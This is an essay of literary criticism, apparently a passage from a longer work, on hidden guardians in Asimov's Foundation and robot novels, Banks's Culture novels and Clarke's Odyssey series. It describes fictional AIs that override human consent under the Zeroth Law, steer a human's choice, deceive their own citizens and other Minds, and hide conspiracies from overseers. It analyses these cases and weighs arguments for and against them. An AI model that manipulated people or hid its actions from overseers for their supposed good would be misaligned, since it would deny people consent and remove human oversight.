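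Unlike Arcadia, the fifty martyrs did not have their emotions adjusted. The guardians would have liked to keep them from weakening this way, but didn't dare because a brain-wave test might have detected it. The martyrs held out anyway. They came closer to real consent than anyone else in the scheme, and they were on the guardians' own side.

### Daneel and the Zeroth Law

*Foundation's Edge* (1982) takes place about five hundred years after Seldon founded the colony, when almost everyone believes the Second Foundation is extinct. Golan Trevize, a councilman on Terminus, doesn't believe it, and when he tries to say so in the council, the mayor, Harla Branno, has him arrested for treason. She privately agrees with him and sends him away to find the guardians for her, but she treats the matter as a state secret, which helps keep them hidden.

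On Trantor, Stor Gendibal, a member of the Second Foundation, discovers that somebody else is manipulating the Plan to keep it on course. His colleagues threaten to expel him, and believe him only when he shows them that someone has changed a local farm woman's mind more delicately than any of them could. The Second Foundation, itself a hidden guardian, reacts much as Terminus did, first refusing to believe that it has a guardian and then hunting for it.

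The search leads to Gaia, a planet where everything, living or not, shares one consciousness while keeping whatever awareness it has of its own. The Gaians want to extend this consciousness to the whole galaxy, which would become a single being called Galaxia. R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot about twenty thousand years old, is responsible for Gaia. Asimov had introduced him in the 1950s as a human detective's partner.

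Zachary Reger's *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (2025) traces how Daneel became a guardian. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Daneel and a telepathic robot called Giskard learn of a plot to make the Earth's surface radioactive. They let it go ahead, reasoning that as the planet slowly becomes uninhabitable, people will leave and settle the galaxy, which will be best for humanity in the end.

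The Zeroth Law allows this because it puts the good of humanity above that of any single person. Calvin trusted the Machines to follow a similar rule while doing individuals very little harm, but the two robots let everyone on Earth lose their planet. It is much harder for a robot to judge whether humanity will be better off in ten thousand years than to see whether a man is drowning, and a mistake can do far more harm under the Zeroth Law than under the First.

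### Trevize's choice

At the end of *Foundation's Edge*, Branno and Gendibal arrive at Gaia, she with a warship and he with his mental powers. The farm woman turns out to be Gaia's agent, and Gaia has deliberately arranged a deadlock among the three of them. Trevize must break it through his ship's computer by giving the galaxy to the First Foundation, which would rule by force, to the Second, which would rule by controlling minds, or to Gaia. The Gaians have led him there because, they say, his mind is untouched and has a remarkable gift of intuition. He chooses Gaia, although the idea of a shared mind makes him uncomfortable.

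Trevize could have turned down Galaxia by picking either of the Foundations, but nobody offered him a galaxy without someone steering it. He couldn't consult the people whose minds would merge, or even tell them he was deciding. He might have refused to choose, but that would presumably have left the two Foundations and Gaia in a stalemate, with no better option in sight.

Trevize explains that he chose Gaia because Galaxia will take so long to form that somebody can still stop it if he is wrong. That is a sensible way to choose when unsure, but it doesn't show that he likes the idea. It is also doubtful that anyone could reverse his choice. Once Galaxia has formed, anyone who wanted to undo it would already be part of it. Before then, the leaders best placed to oppose it are Branno and Gendibal, and Gaia immediately adjusts their minds so that each believes they have won a minor victory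 and that Gaia doesn't exist.

Trevize isn't satisfied with his decision and spends *Foundation and Earth* (1986) looking for humanity's lost home world, hoping to learn whether he was right. He finds Daneel on the Moon and learns that the robot has been working towards Galaxia as the best way to protect humanity as a whole. Darell wanted to fight whoever was manipulating him, but according to Reger, meeting Daneel puts Trevize's mind at ease.

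Trevize also finds the reason he was looking for. He argues that invaders from another galaxy might come and would conquer or destroy a divided humanity, whereas Galaxia can't turn against itself. Reger sees Asimov's own politics in this. In a 1987 editorial, Asimov argued that peoples who refuse to unite get swallowed up by those who do. But the threat of invasion is a reason for some kind of unity, which a well-run empire might provide. Trevize also made his choice before he thought of the threat, so it can't have been his reason at the time. And even if he is right about the invaders and Galaxia would be useful, Daneel may not have had the right to arrange it.

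### Why Daneel would want a human's approval

The Machines never asked anyone's permission, and Daneel seems powerful enough to do without it. David Brin offered an explanation for why he seeks it at a 1996 conference in California, where he spoke with Greg Bear and Gregory Benford. Asimov's estate had signed up all three novelists to continue the series. In the transcript, Bear, Benford and Brin's *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation* (1997), Brin says that the Zeroth Law allows the robots to do anything they can rationalise as good for humanity. But the older Laws still bother them, "like an itch to be scratched", and they would feel better if a human ordered them to do it. So, in Brin's account, they moulded Seldon to be obsessed with predictability and then asked him for a science of it. They brought up Trevize to believe that he is always right, so that he would order them to do what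 they had already decided.

Joseph Miller, the discussion's chair, found this plausible but still thought Asimov meant the robots to have some direct knowledge of the future, from which they knew that it had to be one Foundation, the other, or Gaia. Brin answered that the robots tell Trevize this, and added, "They would put it that way, wouldn't they?"

Nothing in the plot of the two novels proves Brin right, and he had a sequel to write. Trevize also crosses the galaxy to find out whether he was wrong, which is strange for a man brought up to trust his own judgment. But the Gaians' assurance that his mind is untouched is weak evidence against Brin, because they want Trevize's vote and because an upbringing doesn't have to involve tampering. Asimov's guardians had already raised one child, whose brain waves were normal, to supply the right answer at the right moment.

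Whether it matters if Daneel influenced Trevize's choice depends on why he wanted approval. If he only needed an order to satisfy his Laws, any human who said yes would do, and preparing one in advance would be safest. If he doubted his own judgment about what was good for humanity, he needed a good judge who was free to disagree, and one he had trained to agree would be useless. He may also have wanted permission from the people he was steering. Trevize couldn't give that in any case, because those people had never asked him to speak for them and didn't know he was doing so.

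Asimov doesn't show what Daneel would have done if Trevize had chosen the First Foundation. Trevize's choice, however freely made, decided something only if Daneel would have dropped Galaxia rather than wait a century and find another man with good intuition.

### The Calvinian robots

Brin planned to include opponents of Daneel in his own novel. He called them Calvinian robots because they worship Susan Calvin. They deny that the Zeroth Law exists, and believe that robots should obey humans and that humans should know the truth about their past. Calvin is an odd choice for them to worship, since she approved of the Machines secretly guiding humanity.

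In the finished book, *Foundation's Triumph* (1999), Daneel's forces have captured thirty of these dissidents and sent them to a secret repair world to be converted to the Zeroth Law, but another robot, Lodovic Trema, hijacks the shipment. Daneel had therefore planned to deal with disagreement among robots by making them agree. The Calvinians have also kept themselves hidden from humans, and the thirty had been plotting against Seldon's project.

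Brin also shows how Seldon feels about being one of the guided. Seldon is old, ill, and one of the very few humans who know that the robots exist. He has realized that a greater mind has made a different plan, which will use the Seldon Plan for a while and then make psychohistory meaningless. He also doubts his own creation, because the idea of a secret elite of mind-controllers doesn't appeal to him, even if they mean well. But he doesn't rebel. He still considers Daneel a friend, and feels he has earned some explanations after a lifetime of doing the robot's bidding. Daneel has given him a banned children's encyclopedia, thousands of years old, which holds more of humanity's deep history than all the Empire's scholars could assemble. Seldon reads it alone in a shielded study.

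### Demerzel

The Apple TV series *Foundation* gives much of Daneel's role to Demerzel, a robot who serves a dynasty of cloned emperors. In Asimov's *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), Demerzel is one of Daneel's disguises. Gizmodo's *The 6 Biggest Moments in the Shocking ‘Foundation’ Season 3 Finale* describes how her story ends in the 2025 episode. Her programming, which dates from the first of these emperors, compels her to serve the dynasty whatever the consequences. Brother Dusk, an ageing clone who is due to die, places the infant heir under a death ray and lets her see it. She understands what he is doing but can't stop herself from stepping into the beam to shield the child, and both she and the child die.

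Daneel could reason his way from protecting people to protecting humanity, but Demerzel can't get around an order to protect one family, and a man who knows about the order can use it to kill her. Anyone who learns a guardian's rules can use them against it, which gives it a motive for secrecy that the First Speaker left out of his lesson.

The series also changes the meeting between the two Foundations. Until then, the First Foundation has not known that the Second exists. While the Mule besieges its home world, its ambassador on Trantor follows a hint from Demerzel to the Imperial Library, where she meets the First Speaker. Gizmodo describes relief and warmth on both sides, and nobody uses a Mental Static device. Demerzel had long believed that she was the last robot. In the closing minutes, after her death, two other robots on the Moon, with the Earth visible behind them, pick up a signal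 from Trantor and discuss who might be trying to involve them in the struggle.

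## Resentment: people who learn that Banks's Culture has used them

The Chelgrians in Iain M. Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000) learn that the Culture, though well-meaning, secretly interfered in their politics and set off a civil war that killed billions. Some of them plan to kill as many people in return. Toran Darell, by contrast, had no deaths to avenge and went after the Second Foundation simply because he hated being controlled.

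That power is the Culture, which appears in nine novels and some shorter fiction. It is a loose federation of seven or eight humanoid species. Its thirty trillion people have no need to work and little to fear, as Banks explains in *A few notes on The Culture* (1994). They live mostly on giant ships and on Orbitals, artificial rings that circle a star. Minds, artificial intelligences far more capable than any human, run both. An organisation called Contact handles relations with other civilisations, and its branch Special Circumstances intervenes in them covertly.

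### The war on Chel

The Chelgrians, an alien species, knew that the Culture existed, but not that it was working to end the caste system they had lived under for thousands of years. According to Wrong Questions' review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), the Culture manipulated Chelgrian politics until a low-caste candidate won high office and began reforms. The low castes gained control of the army and used it to take revenge on the castes above them. Andy Johnson, who presents a podcast on classic science fiction, says the resulting war lasted about fifty days and killed four and a half billion Chelgrians, while the Wrong Questions review and Publishers Weekly's *Look to Windward* both give five billion.

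The war on Chel ended only when the Culture confessed its part in it, perhaps because both sides then had somebody else to blame. Asimov's guardians, by contrast, expect exposure to ruin their good work. Ziller, a composer who had left Chel before the war in disgust at the caste system, thinks that blaming the Culture did the Chelgrians no good in the long run, because it spared them from looking at their own behaviour.

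A group of high-caste Chelgrians then sends Major Quilan, whose wife died in the war, to Masaq' Orbital, where Ziller lives. Officially, Quilan has come to persuade the composer to go home. His real mission is to destroy the Hub, the Mind that runs the Orbital. The plotters expect about a tenth of the inhabitants to die in the chaos. Kirkus Reviews' review of *Look to Windward* puts the population at about fifty billion, so a tenth would be about five billion people.

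The plotters aim for that number because of the Chelgrian-Puen, Chelgrians who have Sublimed, or left the physical universe. The Chelgrian-Puen run a real heaven for dead Chelgrians whose personalities were recorded in time, and have announced that the war dead can't enter until an equal number of Culture citizens have died.

### Deaths, deceit and presumption

The demand for an equal number of deaths suggests that the Chelgrians resent the killing. But a plotter who felt no anger would still have a reason to go ahead, because he wants his friends to get into heaven. The plotters also believe that the caste system is part of the natural order. One of Quilan's superiors bullies a helpless low-caste servant and then murders him while Quilan watches. People like this would probably have hated the Culture for reforming the caste system even if the reform had worked.

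If the reforms had gone peacefully and the Culture had admitted its role twenty years later, the high castes would have been furious at losing their position and the low castes might have been grateful, but nobody would have demanded five billion lives. The deaths that followed the reforms therefore explain the scale of the revenge, but not all of the anger.

If the Culture had supported the reformers openly, there might still have been a war, but the Chelgrians would have known whose candidate they were choosing and would have shared the responsibility. The deceit does the most damage to the low castes, though nobody in the plot complains about this. A low-caste Chelgrian had finally won high office, and it turned out that foreigners had arranged it.

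The Culture's presumption would be a reason for resentment even if nobody had died or lied. It has admitted that it made a mistake with Chel, but it has never admitted that it had no right to intervene. Quilan wonders whether the people he is about to kill are really to blame for Chel. Huyler, a dead general whose personality shares Quilan's head to keep watch on him, asks whether any of them has suggested disbanding Contact, or even reining in Special Circumstances.

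Huyler also thinks the Culture made the mistake because it has become so used to success that it tries to intervene with as few ships and resources as it can, for the sake of elegance. Banks gives much the same explanation in *Look to Windward was published in 2000*, on his official website, where he says that Contact and Special Circumstances were "trying to finesse it too much". The Culture's excuse is that it wasn't used to dealing with a predator species that also had castes, but Banks says this isn't good enough.

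### Quilan and the Hub

Quilan doesn't seem to resent the Culture very much. His wife died too suddenly for anyone to record her personality, so she isn't in heaven, and he wants the same oblivion. He accepted the mission because it would kill him. He also let his superiors hide his memory of the mission in case somebody on Masaq' read his mind, and the memory returns gradually. A hidden guardian might conceal someone's purpose in the same way, but Quilan agreed to it beforehand, whereas the Chelgrians never agreed to anything of the kind with the Culture.

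The plot had little chance of success. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, Special Circumstances had recruited Huyler years earlier, before the war. So the novel's sharpest criticism of the Culture comes from someone who works for it. He may have been keeping up his cover, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

The Hub has known about Quilan's mission and makes sure that it harms nobody else. It tells him that it means to die too. Eight hundred years earlier it was the Mind of a warship, the *Lasting Damage*, in the Culture's war against the Idirans, a religious empire. It lost its twin in that war. It also destroyed Orbitals that some inhabitants had refused to leave, and it has never stopped remembering them. Light from two stars that the war destroyed reaches Masaq' a few weeks apart, and the Hub has decided to die when the second arrives, once it has arranged for another Mind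 to take over. It would like the company of somebody who understands, and the two of them die together.

Quilan and the Hub are both old soldiers who have lost the person closest to them, and both want to die. They understand each other, but they don't settle what the Culture owes to Chel. Quilan has no authority to forgive anyone on behalf of the five billion dead, and the Hub doesn't seem to have planned the intervention.

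The Culture treats the plotters quite differently. Once it has foiled the plot, it sends a shape-changing weapon after one of their killers, and the weapon tortures him to death. In The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (2009), the literary critic Alan Jacobs points out that nobody else is there to be frightened by the torture, and asks whether Banks got carried away or wanted to suggest that something has gone wrong in Special Circumstances. Nobody in the Culture suffers anything similar for the war, which did kill billions.

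The plotters also had help from an advanced civilisation that Banks never identifies. TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / The Culture* notes that the Hub suggests the helper could have been a faction of the Culture that wanted to shake the rest out of its complacency. The Hub has no proof, and one contributor objects that this would mean sacrificing a lot to make a point. But if the Hub is right, the Culture also secretly steered the Chelgrians' revenge against itself.

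### When the plan works

The Wrong Questions reviewer thinks Chel is a poor test of the Culture's right to intervene. Anyone can condemn an intervention that killed billions of people, and such failures are extremely rare. It is harder to say whether the Culture should interfere even when everything goes to plan.

In *The Player of Games* (1988), Jernau Gurgeh is one of the Culture's best game players, and he is bored. Mawhrin-Skel, a small drone that says Special Circumstances rejected it, tempts him to cheat in a game against a brilliant young girl and then blackmails him with the evidence. Gurgeh ends up accepting Contact's offer to visit the Empire of Azad, a cruel state that chooses its emperor through a tournament in an enormously complicated game. He reaches the final, and the empire collapses after he outplays the emperor, Nicosar.

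Flere-Imsaho, the drone that travelled with Gurgeh, then tells him that the Culture used him. On the night before the final, it had told Nicosar that Gurgeh was the Culture's champion and that the Culture would take over the empire if he won. Gurgeh takes this fairly quietly and goes home. On the last page the narrator signs its name, and the reader learns that Flere-Imsaho is also Mawhrin-Skel, the drone that blackmailed Gurgeh, and that Gurgeh has spent years with it without knowing this.

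The sociologist Werner Binder, in *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth* (2020), describes Gurgeh as a dissatisfied citizen who comes to terms with his society. Gurgeh does so only because he doesn't know everything it did to him. Plenty of people would forgive an employer for hiding the real purpose of a job, but they might feel differently if they found out that the employer had also trapped them into taking it.

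*Inversions* (1998) takes place on a planet with kings and torturers, where nobody has heard of the Culture. Vosill, a foreign doctor, treats King Quience and advises him on how to govern. In another country, a bodyguard called DeWar protects the ruler and tells the ruler's young son stories about a land of plenty, where two friends disagree about whether to interfere with poorer peoples. Joseph Norman notes in his doctoral thesis on the whole series, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, that readers widely take the novel to show Special Circumstances agents working under cover. Someone who read this novel before the others in the series could easily miss that connection.

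Vosill's assistant, Oelph, tells her half of the story. He loves her and is grateful to her, but he never works out who she was and thinks of her as a clever woman from a distant country. Her advice to the king would be fairly easy to accept even if her identity were discovered, since he can judge it on its merits and ignore it. But several people who threaten her die in ways that nobody at court can explain, and Oelph might have felt differently if he had known why.

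### Minds that deceive other Minds

The Culture can also guide its own citizens. In *Excession* (1996), a few Minds want to act against the Affront, a jovial species that enjoys hurting other creatures. Most of the Culture prefers to civilise the Affront slowly. The conspirators let the Affront steal a store of old Culture warships, which gives the Culture a reason to fight a war that the Affront can't win. The conspirators hide the scheme from other Minds and humans.

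Some other Minds become suspicious and warn each other. The *Attitude Adjuster*, a ship that helps with the theft, eventually destroys itself in remorse. The conspirators have quite good reasons, since the Affront's victims are suffering while the Culture takes its time. But Special Circumstances could have said the same about the low castes on Chel. The conspirators treat the rest of the Culture as the Culture treats everyone else, and the Minds that find out dislike it, as the Chelgrians did.

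### The holy book in *The Hydrogen Sonata*

In *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), the secret belongs to the Zihdren rather than the Culture. The Zihdren planted the holy book of the Gzilt, a much younger civilisation that is now about to Sublime. The book contained scientific claims that later proved correct, which convinced the Gzilt that they were special. Shortly before they leave, a ship arrives with a confession that the Zihdren planted the book, and a Gzilt warship destroys the ship to keep the news quiet.

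A group of Culture ships investigates and confirms the story. The ships decide not to tell the Gzilt, who are about to take a step that almost nobody reverses. They couldn't easily have asked the Gzilt whether they wanted to know, because the question would have revealed most of what the ships had learned.

The Zihdren planted the book as a kind of experiment, so they may not count as hidden guardians. The Culture ships come closer. They didn't write the book, but they are now hiding the truth about it for what they take to be the Gzilt's good. The Culture confessed on Chel, which stopped a war, but here it keeps quiet and the Gzilt leave in peace. In both cases it seems to have worked out which choice would do less harm, and it didn't treat the truth as something it simply owed the people concerned.

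### The Culture's statistics

In an appendix to the first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Banks writes that the Culture's Contact section could prove statistically, with "apologetic smugness", that its methods of intervention improved people's lives without harming their societies as a whole. Diziet Sma, an agent in *Use of Weapons* (1990), is less sure. While recruiting Cheradenine Zakalwe, she tells him that "we even think we can prove it", but that nobody can be certain, least of all in Special Circumstances.

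A high success rate doesn't prove that the Culture's interventions save more lives than are lost. Suppose 999 of a thousand interventions saved two million lives each, or about two billion in all, and the other was Chel, where about five billion people died. The net loss would be about three billion lives. If each success had saved ten million lives instead, there would be a net gain of about five billion. Banks doesn't supply the figures that would settle this.

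The Culture also has to estimate what would have happened if it had done nothing. In *Consider Phlebas*, the agent Perosteck Balveda is so troubled by the Idiran war that she has herself put into storage, to be woken only when the Culture can show that the war was justified, meaning that without it the Idirans would probably have killed more people by then than the war did. The war killed 851.4 billion, and she sleeps for more than four centuries. Assuming a steady rate, the Idirans would have killed about two billion people a year.

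Her test is almost impossible to fail, however, because the number of deaths in the war is fixed, while the number it prevented keeps rising for as long as the peace lasts. Even if the Idirans would have killed only one person a year, the war would pass the test after 851 billion years. Several million other people had asked to be woken on the same terms, most of them with the same grim humour. Balveda chooses to die a few months after the Culture wakes her with its proof.

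In Banks's novella *The State of the Art*, a Contact ship visits Earth in 1977. Sma argues for intervention, while a colleague would like to destroy the planet. Contact decides to leave Earth alone as a control group, so that it can compare us with the worlds it helps. This is a standard way to estimate what would have happened without help, but nobody on Earth has agreed to take part or even knows that there is an experiment.

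People can also disagree about what counts as an improvement. In *Use of Weapons*, the old politician Tsoldrin Beychae warns Zakalwe that the Culture wants other people to be like it and that it thinks machines should run every civilisation. If Contact measures success by its own values, its results will look good whenever it gets its way. This doesn't matter much on Chel, where being safe from murder is surely better for a servant by any standard, but it matters more when Contact has to decide whether a people who have given up their religion are better off.

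The Culture's record of success can also make its next intervention riskier. If Huyler and Banks are right, the Culture took chances on Chel because so many earlier operations had worked. But those operations were a poor guide to Chel, where the Culture used fewer ships and resources and was dealing with a species that was unusual in at least two ways.

Better statistics might show that the Culture was right to take the risk, given what it knew, but they wouldn't answer every complaint. Quilan could accept that the risk was justified and still object that his wife hadn't agreed to it.

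### Whether the Culture is a utopia

Banks was sure he would like to live in the Culture. Binder quotes a 1989 interview in which he called it "my idea of a perfect society", and Banks later said it was as close to perfect as anything remotely human could get. Several of his critics find it harder to like, mainly because of Contact.

In *Why the Culture Wins*, Joseph Heath argues that technology has solved all of the Culture's practical problems, so its people have only hobbies left, and a hobby can't give meaning to a life because anyone can drop it. He thinks Contact gives them a purpose by spreading freedom to other peoples, but it also turns other societies into copies of the Culture. Heath concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself, and compares it to the Borg, the aliens in *Star Trek* who absorb everyone they meet. He thinks Banks tricks readers into sympathising with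 such a society.

Banks partly agrees about the motive. *Consider Phlebas* describes good works as the "sole justification" for the Culture's comfortable life, and he writes in his notes that its people would find pure enjoyment slightly empty. This gives the Chelgrians another grievance, since they died partly so that strangers could feel useful. The Wrong Questions reviewer compares the interventions to the dangerous sports that people on Masaq' play for excitement. But wanting to feel useful isn't wrong in itself. A volunteer doctor may work for that reason and do her patients nothing but good, as long as she treats them with their consent.

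Heath also claims that the Culture has no purpose except to copy itself, which is harder to accept. Banks writes in his notes that any self-respecting artificial intelligence would hate a universe in which uniformity had replaced diversity. Heath could reply that this is just how the Culture likes to see itself. Still, the ships in *The Hydrogen Sonata* let the Gzilt leave the universe without trying to convert them, which the Borg would never do.

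Jacobs thinks the Culture is a liberal utopia that is bluntly paternalistic towards everybody else, and compares its foreign policy to George W. Bush's. He is especially interested in why the Minds failed to foresee the war on Chel. They can manage billions of their own citizens, but those citizens speak Marain, a language that Minds designed to shape how people think. Jacobs suspects that the Minds are good at controlling people who already live on their terms and much worse at predicting anyone else. If he is right, the Culture is least reliable in the places where Special Circumstances works.

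Fetlińska, writing about the character of the Minds, mentions work by the political scholars Chris Brown (2001) and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson and James Heilman (2008) on whether the Culture's politics are consistent. Binder argues that the Culture's problems come from liberalism itself and can arise without bad intentions. A society that believes everyone should be free has reason both to leave the Chelgrians alone and to free the Chelgrians' servants, but it can't do both.

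Norman disagrees with critics who call the Culture an empire, and he reports that Banks rejected the word. He sees the Culture as a way of life that keeps changing and constantly examines itself, partly to avoid becoming an empire. But according to Huyler, when the Culture examined itself over Chel, it didn't go as far as asking whether Contact should exist.

Boris the Brave (2025), in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, goes furthest in arguing that the Minds manipulate their own citizens. He deliberately reads the novels against their intended meaning and won't accept "the plot needed it" as an explanation. He finds the citizens suspiciously alike. Even Gurgeh, supposedly an oddity, shares nearly all of the Culture's values, and nobody raises an army of clones, though the technology would allow it. He suspects genetic changes or extremely subtle propaganda. He also calls Special Circumstances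 a sham, because the Minds could build better operatives than any of its humans, and thinks people in the Culture are closer to pets than to independent agents.

Some of this evidence has other explanations. Banks says in his notes that almost everyone in the Culture carries altered genes, and that by convention each person has one child. People who have everything they need may also have fewer reasons to behave badly. One commenter replied that the citizens do disagree, and recalled a centuries-long quarrel in *Look to Windward* about a huge cable-car system. Another asked about a ship he couldn't find in the novels, and Boris the Brave deleted the line and admitted that an AI had made the ship up.

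His point about Special Circumstances is more awkward for the Culture. If a Mind could have built a better player than Gurgeh, nobody needed to blackmail him. Perhaps a humanoid's victory made a better impression on Azad. But if the Culture's people need to feel that they matter, that would also have been a reason to use one of them.

In most of the novels, the Minds appear to rule their own citizens openly, and only the conspirators in *Excession* are clearly hidden guardians. Rule by such kind and powerful masters may still be a form of domination, but citizens who dislike it can leave, and a whole faction broke away when the Culture decided to fight the Idirans. The Chelgrians didn't have that choice because they didn't know the Culture was using them.

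## Resignation and sabotage: Clarke's Overlords and monoliths

Anyone who dislikes the Culture can leave it, but the people in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) learn their guardians' purpose only when it is too late to refuse it, and most of them give up. In the last of his four *Space Odyssey* novels, a few people learn in time what their guardian may be about to do, and they sabotage it.

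Giving up in this way is resignation, in which people stop resisting a guardian without coming to approve of it. Susan Calvin, by contrast, approves of the Machines. Resignation and approval can look the same from outside, since neither involves resistance.

### The parents in *Childhood's End*

The Overlords park their ships above the world's main cities and take charge of international affairs, supposedly to keep humanity from destroying itself. They bring peace and prosperity. Karellen, the Overlord who supervises Earth, hides his people's appearance for fifty years and their purpose for much longer. More than a century after they arrive, human children begin to develop psychic powers. Karellen then explains that the Overlords serve the Overmind, a vast cosmic intelligence, and have been looking after Earth until its children were ready to join it.

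By then the children are merging into a single mind, so the explanation comes too late for anyone to act on. The Overlords move the children to a continent of their own. No more human children are born, and many of the parents die or kill themselves. Jan Rodricks, who had stowed away to the Overlords' planet, comes home to find that he is the last man alive. The Overlords offer to take him with them, but he stays to describe the end of the Earth as it happens. He comes closest to acceptance, though he can choose only how he dies.

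*Clarke's Utopian Vision* describes *Childhood's End* as sombre and contrasts it with *2001*, which it treats as optimistic. *Clarke, Arthur C. 1917–*, an overview of criticism, mentions British colonialism as a subtext, which fits the way the Overlords keep order on another species' planet until they think its people have matured. In the novel, the children destroy the Earth as they leave, though the overview blames the aliens. The Overlords can't join the Overmind, so they may be as resigned as the parents.

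### What the monolith did to the man-apes

*2001* (Clarke, 1968) begins three million years ago in Africa, where a tribe of man-apes is starving among herds of animals they have never thought to eat. One morning they find a transparent slab three times as tall as their leader, Moon-Watcher. He licks it, decides it isn't food, and forgets about it.

That evening the monolith starts to drum and glow, and the tribe gathers round in a trance. The monolith takes over their bodies one at a time and tests them. One ties a knot in a stalk of grass. Moon-Watcher throws stones at a target, and when his fourth lands close to the centre he feels intense pleasure. Those who fail feel pain. On later nights the monolith shows him a family of four plump man-apes until he becomes dissatisfied with his own life. It also rearranges his brain in ways his descendants will inherit. One man-ape drops dead while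 trying to tap two stones together. The lessons stop for a night while the monolith analyses its mistake, then resume.

Moon-Watcher eventually picks up a pointed stone and kills a warthog. Within a year the tribe has all the meat it wants. It has also killed a leopard, whose head Moon-Watcher uses to kill the leader of a rival tribe.

Moon-Watcher feels "a dull resentment" while the monolith is moving his limbs, but he remembers none of it the next day. Clarke adds that if the man-apes had thought about their new prosperity, they might have boasted that they had achieved it by themselves, though the reader knows they hadn't. In the modern part of the novel, people find a second monolith buried on the Moon, and it sends a signal towards Saturn. They can tell that somebody visited long ago, but not what the visitors did in Africa. The astronaut David Bowman follows the signal, enters a third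 monolith and becomes something more than human.

A thousand years later, people have guessed what the monolith did in Africa, and Bowman confirms it to his old crewmate Frank Poole. Poole calls it an "evolutionary kick in the pants, for better or for worse" and moves on. Toran Darell went to war over far less interference, but he could imagine his life without the Second Foundation, while Poole would probably not have existed without the monolith.

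### The creatures in Jupiter

In *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), the builders' experiments help one species and destroy others. Bowman, whom they now use as a probe, finds simple creatures under the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, and living gasbags the size of cities in the clouds of Jupiter itself. The builders decide that the Europans might become intelligent and that the Jovians almost certainly won't. Monoliths then multiply inside Jupiter until it turns into a small star, which people name Lucifer. The change warms Europa and kills everything that lived in Jupiter. Humanity receives a broadcast saying that it may have all these worlds except Europa, where it must not land.

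The astronauts who see Jupiter ignite don't know about the Jovians. Their descendants live by the light of the new star for a thousand years before anyone finds out that its ignition killed the Jovians. In *2061: Odyssey Three* (1987), a hijacker forces a ship down on Europa and most of those aboard survive, so the ban on landing there isn't quite absolute, but people still don't learn what is behind it.

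These novels don't fit together very well, and Clarke said in a note to *2061* that readers should take them as variations on a theme. *3001, The Final Odyssey, Arthur C. Clarke*, a review on a personal site, points out that Clarke ignored the epilogue of *2061* when he wrote the next book, even though he had titled it "3001". In the epilogue of *2010*, set in the year 20,001, a monolith still guards Europa and the Europans worship it, which is hard to reconcile with what humans do to the monoliths in the last novel.

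### The report and the reply

The prologue to *3001 The Final Odyssey* (Clarke, 1997) largely repeats Clarke's account in *2001* of the motives of the builders, whom he calls the Firstborn. They had found nothing in the galaxy more precious than mind, so they encouraged it wherever they could, like farmers, and "sometimes, dispassionately, they had to weed". Like the Arisians, they count as hidden guardians only if the guided are defined broadly, in this case as minds in general, since it would be odd to say that they acted for the good of the Jovians.

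The human characters don't read this prologue. They learn about the monoliths from Poole, whom the ship's computer HAL killed on Bowman's mission. A space-tug finds his frozen body, and doctors revive him. He lands on Europa, where Bowman and HAL now exist as programs in the monolith's memory. He calls the pair Halman. Halman tells him that the monolith is an immensely powerful machine with no consciousness, and that some of its systems may have started to fail. Halman also shows him a recording of the Jovians. The Europans have made no progress in the thousand years since the Jovians died, and Poole asks whether intelligence is the only thing that matters.

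Some decades later, Halman calls him with a warning. Early in the twenty-first century, just after what people now call the Century of Torture, the monolith sent a report on humanity to its superior, 450 light-years away. The answer is now arriving. Publishers Weekly's *3001 the Final Odyssey* describes the original signal as a request for further orders and says the story has no real tension until this point. Halman also says that a recent stellar explosion, which everyone had assumed was an accident, was a judgement on somebody.

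Halman can only guess what the new instructions are, but he is pessimistic. Kirkus Reviews makes his warning sound more certain than it is, summarising it as news that the distant intelligences have decided to destroy humankind.

The seven members of the Europa Committee, which has studied Europa for centuries, meet in Poole's flat. One asks whether they can negotiate. Kraussman, a physicist, asks with whom, since the monolith only carries out its program and its superior is so far away that a reply to an appeal would take nine hundred years. A bomb probably wouldn't work either. Then a quiet member suggests a Trojan horse.

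A vault on the Moon holds the worst computer viruses anyone has ever written. They make a machine start a task that it can never finish. Calculating every digit of pi is a crude example, but even a simple computer would detect that, so the viruses disguise the task as one that will end. The monolith may be more advanced than anything humans have built, but it has to obey the same laws of logic, and without consciousness it probably can't monitor itself very well. Halman agrees to carry in five copies each of twenty viruses and to release them only if he thinks it necessary, though they may destroy him too.

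One night, people on Ganymede, another of the moons, wake to find that Lucifer has gone dark. Millions of monoliths have joined into a disc ten thousand kilometres wide that blocks its light, and another screen blocks the Sun. Halman has already told Poole, in a message that starts "It is beginning", that he has infected the monolith. The screens break up and vanish. Halman escapes onto a storage tablet, but the viruses have infected him as well, so the humans he saved lock him in the vault.

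In the epilogue, the Firstborn put off judging humanity until the "Last Days", so they may never have condemned it. The prologue mentions that their instruments no longer always obeyed them and sometimes found goals of their own, so the order could have come from another faulty machine. Clarke doesn't reveal whether it did, or what the superior will do when it notices that its monoliths are gone. A LibraryThing reviewer finds it ironic that a novel so critical of religion begins and ends with near-divine beings who may yet pass sentence on humanity.

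### Whether the sabotage is a verdict

In sabotaging the monolith, the committee treats it as a dangerous machine that somebody has to switch off. The members never discuss whether the Firstborn have a right to rule, although Clarke calls the chapter in which the monoliths vanish "Deicide", which suggests a revolt against the gods. The A.V. Club's *Arthur C. Clarke* complains that the characters tackle the threat methodically, at the expense of mystery, and Kirkus Reviews says that Clarke no longer writes drama and simply reports. These may be weaknesses in the novel, but they are also good evidence that the committee sees the sabotage as a practical task.

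The sabotage is self-defence, and it is compatible with almost any opinion of the guardian. If the superior had sent a cure for cancer, nobody would have opened the vault, although its right to interfere would have been the same. If the committee had come to believe that the Firstborn were humanity's lawful rulers, it would presumably still have sent the viruses, just as a prisoner who thinks the court had every right to try him may still run away from the firing squad.

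Oconnor, who chairs the committee, explains that the threat could be a false alarm but is so grave that they must treat it as real until they have absolute proof that it isn't. This justifies preparing a weapon, which risks little, better than it justifies using one, because a mistaken attack would also do serious harm. Humans might kill Halman, leave the Europans without their protector and make an enemy of the Firstborn over a harmless message. The committee partly allows for this by leaving the decision to Halman, who can better see what the monolith is doing.

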